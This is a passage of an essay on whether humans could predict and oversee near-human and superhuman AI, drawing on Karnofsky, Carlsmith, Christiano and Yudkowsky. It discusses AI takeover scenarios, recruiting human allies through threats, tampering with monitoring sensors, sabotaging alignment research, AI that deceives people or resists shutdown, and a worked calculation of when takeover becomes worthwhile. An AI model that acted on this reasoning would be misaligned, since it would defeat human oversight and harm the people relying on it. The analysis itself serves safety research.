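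It is less clear how close AI is to doing research on its own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was a few years away, but both run companies that are trying to build one. Chan and colleagues note that the standard tests mostly cover software engineering, and that there is much less evidence about how well AI chooses which research ideas to pursue. In one early experiment, AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

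To estimate the length of a modest stage, suppose it begins when a system can reliably do what takes an expert a month (about 170 hours) and ends when a system can do what would take an expert ten years (about 20,000 hours). That is about a 120-fold increase, or nearly seven doublings. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every seven months, the stage lasts about four years. If it doubles every four months, the stage lasts a little over two. The start, the end and both doubling times are assumptions, and researchers have no measurements of AI on tasks anywhere near this long.

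The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, even though the systems would by then be helping to build their successors. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If AI research sped up by the same factor of ten at the start of the stage, four years would become about five months, and two years would become less than three months.

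Chan and colleagues mention that a shortage of computing power and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could dampen such a speed-up. Suppose half of the time in AI research is spent waiting for computers to finish experiments, and automation makes only the other half ten times faster. The work then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so the four-year stage shrinks only to about 26 months. The length of the stage therefore depends at least as much on what slows research down as on the current pace of progress.

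In forecasting, the estimated length of the modest stage depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. On Metaculus, the AI team gained about 19 points on the professionals in roughly a year, up to spring 2026, but only one more point by the summer. Suppose the modest stage lasts until the AI team leads by 20 points, the professionals' lead in mid-2025. At the faster rate, that would take about a year from summer 2026. At one point per season, with three or four seasons a year, it would take five to seven years. If the slower rate is the start of a plateau, the AI team will never reach a 20-point lead.

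### Many fast copies

AIs no cleverer than a person could still form a much more formidable group. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, supposes that in about 2036 a company builds a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. From published estimates of both, he concludes that the company could run several hundred million copies for about a year each with the computing power it used for training. That is between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population, and more than a thousand times Google's workforce.

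If each copy needs a hundred times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, the same hardware can run several million copies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, uses a similar number in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes a system that its developers could run as millions of copies on the hardware used to train it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow physical processes and software might limit them. He thinks computer clusters will be large enough to do this by about 2027.

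Speed reduces the time people have for prediction. An instance that runs all day at 10 times human speed does 240 hours of human work, or thirty 8-hour days. At 100 times human speed, it does 300 days' worth, more than most people work in a year. A supervisor who checked every morning would find between a month's and a year's worth of new work. Having a whole day per move helped the crowd in the games against Kasparov and Carlsen, but here the AI would have most of the thinking time.

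It is uncertain how much stronger speed makes an agent. Kasparov's simultaneous exhibitions suggest that halving a player's time lowers their playing strength by roughly 40 rating points. At that rate, thinking 10 times as fast adds about 130 points and thinking 100 times as fast adds about 270. A 270-point lead gives an expected score of 0.83, so speed alone would make one of two equal players clearly stronger, but not unbeatable. Speed may matter more or less in research or hacking than in chess.

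The number of copies also matters because, like a crowd of chess players, a large group is more likely than any single member to find a rare idea. The group could therefore regularly do things nobody had foreseen, even though each copy was easy to predict.

Copies of one model share the same training, however, so they would have fewer such ideas than the same number of people. They are also easier to study, because a developer can put the same model through a situation thousands of times before releasing it, and one copy's behavior is good evidence about the others. This advantage is smaller if the copies can tell a test from real use, or if each goes on to learn different things.

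In *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a self-described non-specialist doubts that anyone would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year, or that the workers would be useful outside certain industries. But the critic finds Karnofsky's conclusion about a takeover plausible and thinks it does not require so many workers. Badly managed workers might also be harder to predict than well-managed ones, because their managers would know less about what each was doing.

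### Uneven abilities and unfamiliar motives

An agent that is weak at one necessary task may have to give up plans that its other abilities would allow. Suppose a plan has four parts, and the agent has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at the first, 90 per cent at each of the next two and 30 per cent at the last. The whole plan then has a 24 per cent chance of success. People who know about the weak ability can rule out many plans and concentrate on the part of a plan that depends on it.

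But an agent may be able to make up for its weaknesses. Karnofsky imagines AI systems recruiting human allies with money, threats or promises, and having them rent property and servers. A system that could not open a bank account would need only one ally to open one for it. An agent's weaknesses are therefore less useful for predicting what it will do if it is good at persuasion, one of the abilities that matter most for strategy.

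Yudkowsky expects that AI able to do something decisive in the world will also be able to manipulate people very well. Christiano thinks research ability could come first, because developers train AI mainly for research, give it research tools and have many copies collaborate. He also suspects that people are poorly adapted to research, which leaves machines more room to overtake them. The evidence since then is mixed. By 2026, AI had solved mathematical problems that specialists had not, but it had also out-persuaded elite debaters in short text conversations.

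How well one agent can predict another also depends on how similar they are, as the comparison of Leela and Stockfish showed. A modestly superhuman AI that thought very differently from people might therefore be harder to predict than a much more capable one that thought like them. Yudkowsky expects AI to be very alien and to understand many things that people do not. Christiano calls this overconfident. AI learns much of what it knows by predicting what people write, so it may learn to think in similar ways, and it may build up scientific knowledge in a way that human scientists would recognise.

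Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, thinks current AI systems may well have strange motives, and he finds some records of their reasoning creepy. He accepts that such motives would make it harder to predict how an AI will act in an unfamiliar situation. But he points out that when AI systems have deceived people or resisted being shut down, they have mostly done so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task. He also compares them with image classifiers, which make some mistakes no human would make but are reliable enough for everyday use.

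In 2026, AI agents near human level at many tasks did things that surprised their developers. This is consistent with Carlsmith's comparison, because a program can be reliable on most photographs and still fail on a few. Whether that reliability is enough depends on how much harm a single failure does.

Christiano himself accepts that even careful people could fail to predict what an AI's action would do. The AI might tamper with the sensors they use to monitor it, by exploiting facts or ways of reasoning they don't know, and they could miss the tampering even after studying the proposed action for a very long time. The eleventh-century householder has the same problem with the air conditioner. Christiano still thinks AI will transform the world before it needs such knowledge, so he expects the problem to become serious later. But an uneven AI could acquire such knowledge in one field while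 it was still ordinary in the rest.

### Help from other people and earlier AI systems

A few people facing a faster and slightly cleverer system could ask its predecessors for help, since these would be closer to it in ability and probably in kind. Experiments with language models give only limited support for relying on predecessors this way. Small models drafted most of a much larger model's words, but they did so by following its text step by step, and models trained to predict one another's arbitrary choices did badly.

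Christiano argues that in almost every field, checking work is much easier than producing it. If so, people don't need to predict what an AI will propose, as long as they can recognise bad proposals. Carlsmith distinguishes kinds of research by how they can be checked. Some research has a clear numerical target, and some can rely on experiments or mathematical proof. Philosophy and long-range forecasting rely mostly on people thinking about the answer, and have a much weaker record of settling disagreements. He is optimistic about checking AI's work on questions that experiments can test, and expects that work to help with the rest. But he thinks it would be hard for ordinary crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory, even with AI assistance.

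He recommends aiming first for AI that can safely do all of alignment research as well as top human experts. People would then have expert help at machine speed without having to trust a superintelligence. The plan depends on the human-level stage lasting long enough to do the research, and he considers running out of time a very serious risk. AI systems that secretly want power might also sabotage their research or hold back their best ideas. People relying on them for predictions would then be worse off than with no help.

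*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that the plan can fail without any sabotage. Much of the work has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic mistakes in judging it, so errors could go undetected. People could also combine sound results into an assessment that is too confident. For example, if ten studies each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain danger, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and miss the danger only when that assumption is wrong, the chance is 10 per cent. A reader who took these studies to be independent would be almost certain that there was no danger.

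Chan and colleagues describe how automating research could make supervision easier or harder. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Automation could also free researchers' time for supervision. But companies might employ fewer researchers, and the rest could lose the hands-on knowledge that lets them notice errors. They call the difference between the supervision the work needs and what it gets the oversight gap. They recommend that companies measure how researchers divide their time and how often AI tries to subvert its instructions, but note that there is still little data on the consequences of automation.

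### Routine actions and the one that matters

Suppose a company runs a million instances of an AI, each of which makes ten decisions a day that could do harm. People predict 99.99 per cent of these decisions correctly, far better than anyone has predicted a strong chess player, but they are still wrong about 1,000 decisions a day. Most of the AI's behaviour is foreseeable, as forecast, but the company can't tell from this whether any of the 1,000 decisions is a disaster.

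Reviewing decisions helps much more with common problems than with rare ones. If the company's staff can review 4,000 of the ten million decisions each day, they see one in 2,500. If one decision in 1,000 is harmful, they will find about four a day and can learn to expect them. If the AI makes a single harmful decision, they have a 1 in 2,500 chance of seeing it that day. Other AI systems could review every decision, but they might not recognise a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

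In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are concerned with that sort of rare and decisive act. Carlsmith restates their argument roughly as follows.

1. Current techniques will produce AI with a tangle of strange motives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such an AI would most want is one that people would consider worthless.
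3. A superintelligent AI could take over the world and bring that about.
4. So if anyone builds superintelligence with current techniques, it will take over and leave a world that is worthless to people.

This is a claim about outcomes, like the novice's confidence about a chess engine. The chapter on how a conflict with AI would go is titled "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, covers the difficulty of containing or keeping up with superintelligent systems.

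The claim is also conditional. In *Book Review*, a reviewer who largely agrees with the book says the claim applies to superintelligence built under something like present conditions, and would add only the word "probably". Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore accept that the first transformative systems will be largely predictable, but they would deny that this makes the next ones safe.

Carlsmith's main objection is to the assumption that an AI could take over the world with almost no effort or risk. If a takeover required no effort and carried no risk, even a slight wish for more power would be enough to make an AI try. But an attempt by a system of intermediate ability could fail, so he considers how much the AI wants the power together with how content it is with its best alternative, how reluctant it is to break the rules, and how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt.

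Invented numbers show how these combine. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 10 and a failed one at −100, its reluctance to break the rules counts for −5, and its alternative is worth 0. If its chance of success is p, it makes the attempt when

10p − 100(1 − p) − 5 > 0

which means when p is above about 95 per cent. A system with a 60 per cent chance would behave well, and so would one with a 90 per cent chance. A system with the same motives and a 96 per cent chance would not. Its ability would have grown only slightly between the last two cases, but its behaviour would have changed completely. So even if an agent's individual steps become harder to predict only gradually, its most important decision may change all at once, and its earlier good behaviour would give no warning.

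Karnofsky expects something similar of a large population of AI systems. He compares them to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid isolated attacks on the government because those would fail, but rise up quickly once they see a chance of winning together. He thinks there would probably be some warning signs, but doubts that people would respond in time.

The sudden change depends on the AI weighing costs and benefits in this way. Carlsmith hopes instead for AI that rejects certain actions whatever their results, as a person with a strict rule against lying would refuse to lie even to prevent several later lies. Such an AI would consider only whether an action followed its instructions. It would behave the same whether its chance of success was 60 or 96 per cent, so people could predict its most important decision from its ordinary ones. He admits that this may not hold for AI that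 also pursues long-term results, because it might find a harmful plan that its rules don't forbid. He is also alarmed at the idea of relying on such rules in AI smarter than people.

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a catastrophe could take the form of an abrupt coup, and that people must get AI right on the first critical attempt. Unlike Yudkowsky, he thinks earlier work can help teach them how, because researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and study AI that deceives its supervisors before any AI is able to take over. He also thinks the shift from weak systems to strong ones need not be drastic, because developers keep training AI as it becomes more capable. He sees a greater problem in companies' incentives. They will probably be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to work on it until it is too late.
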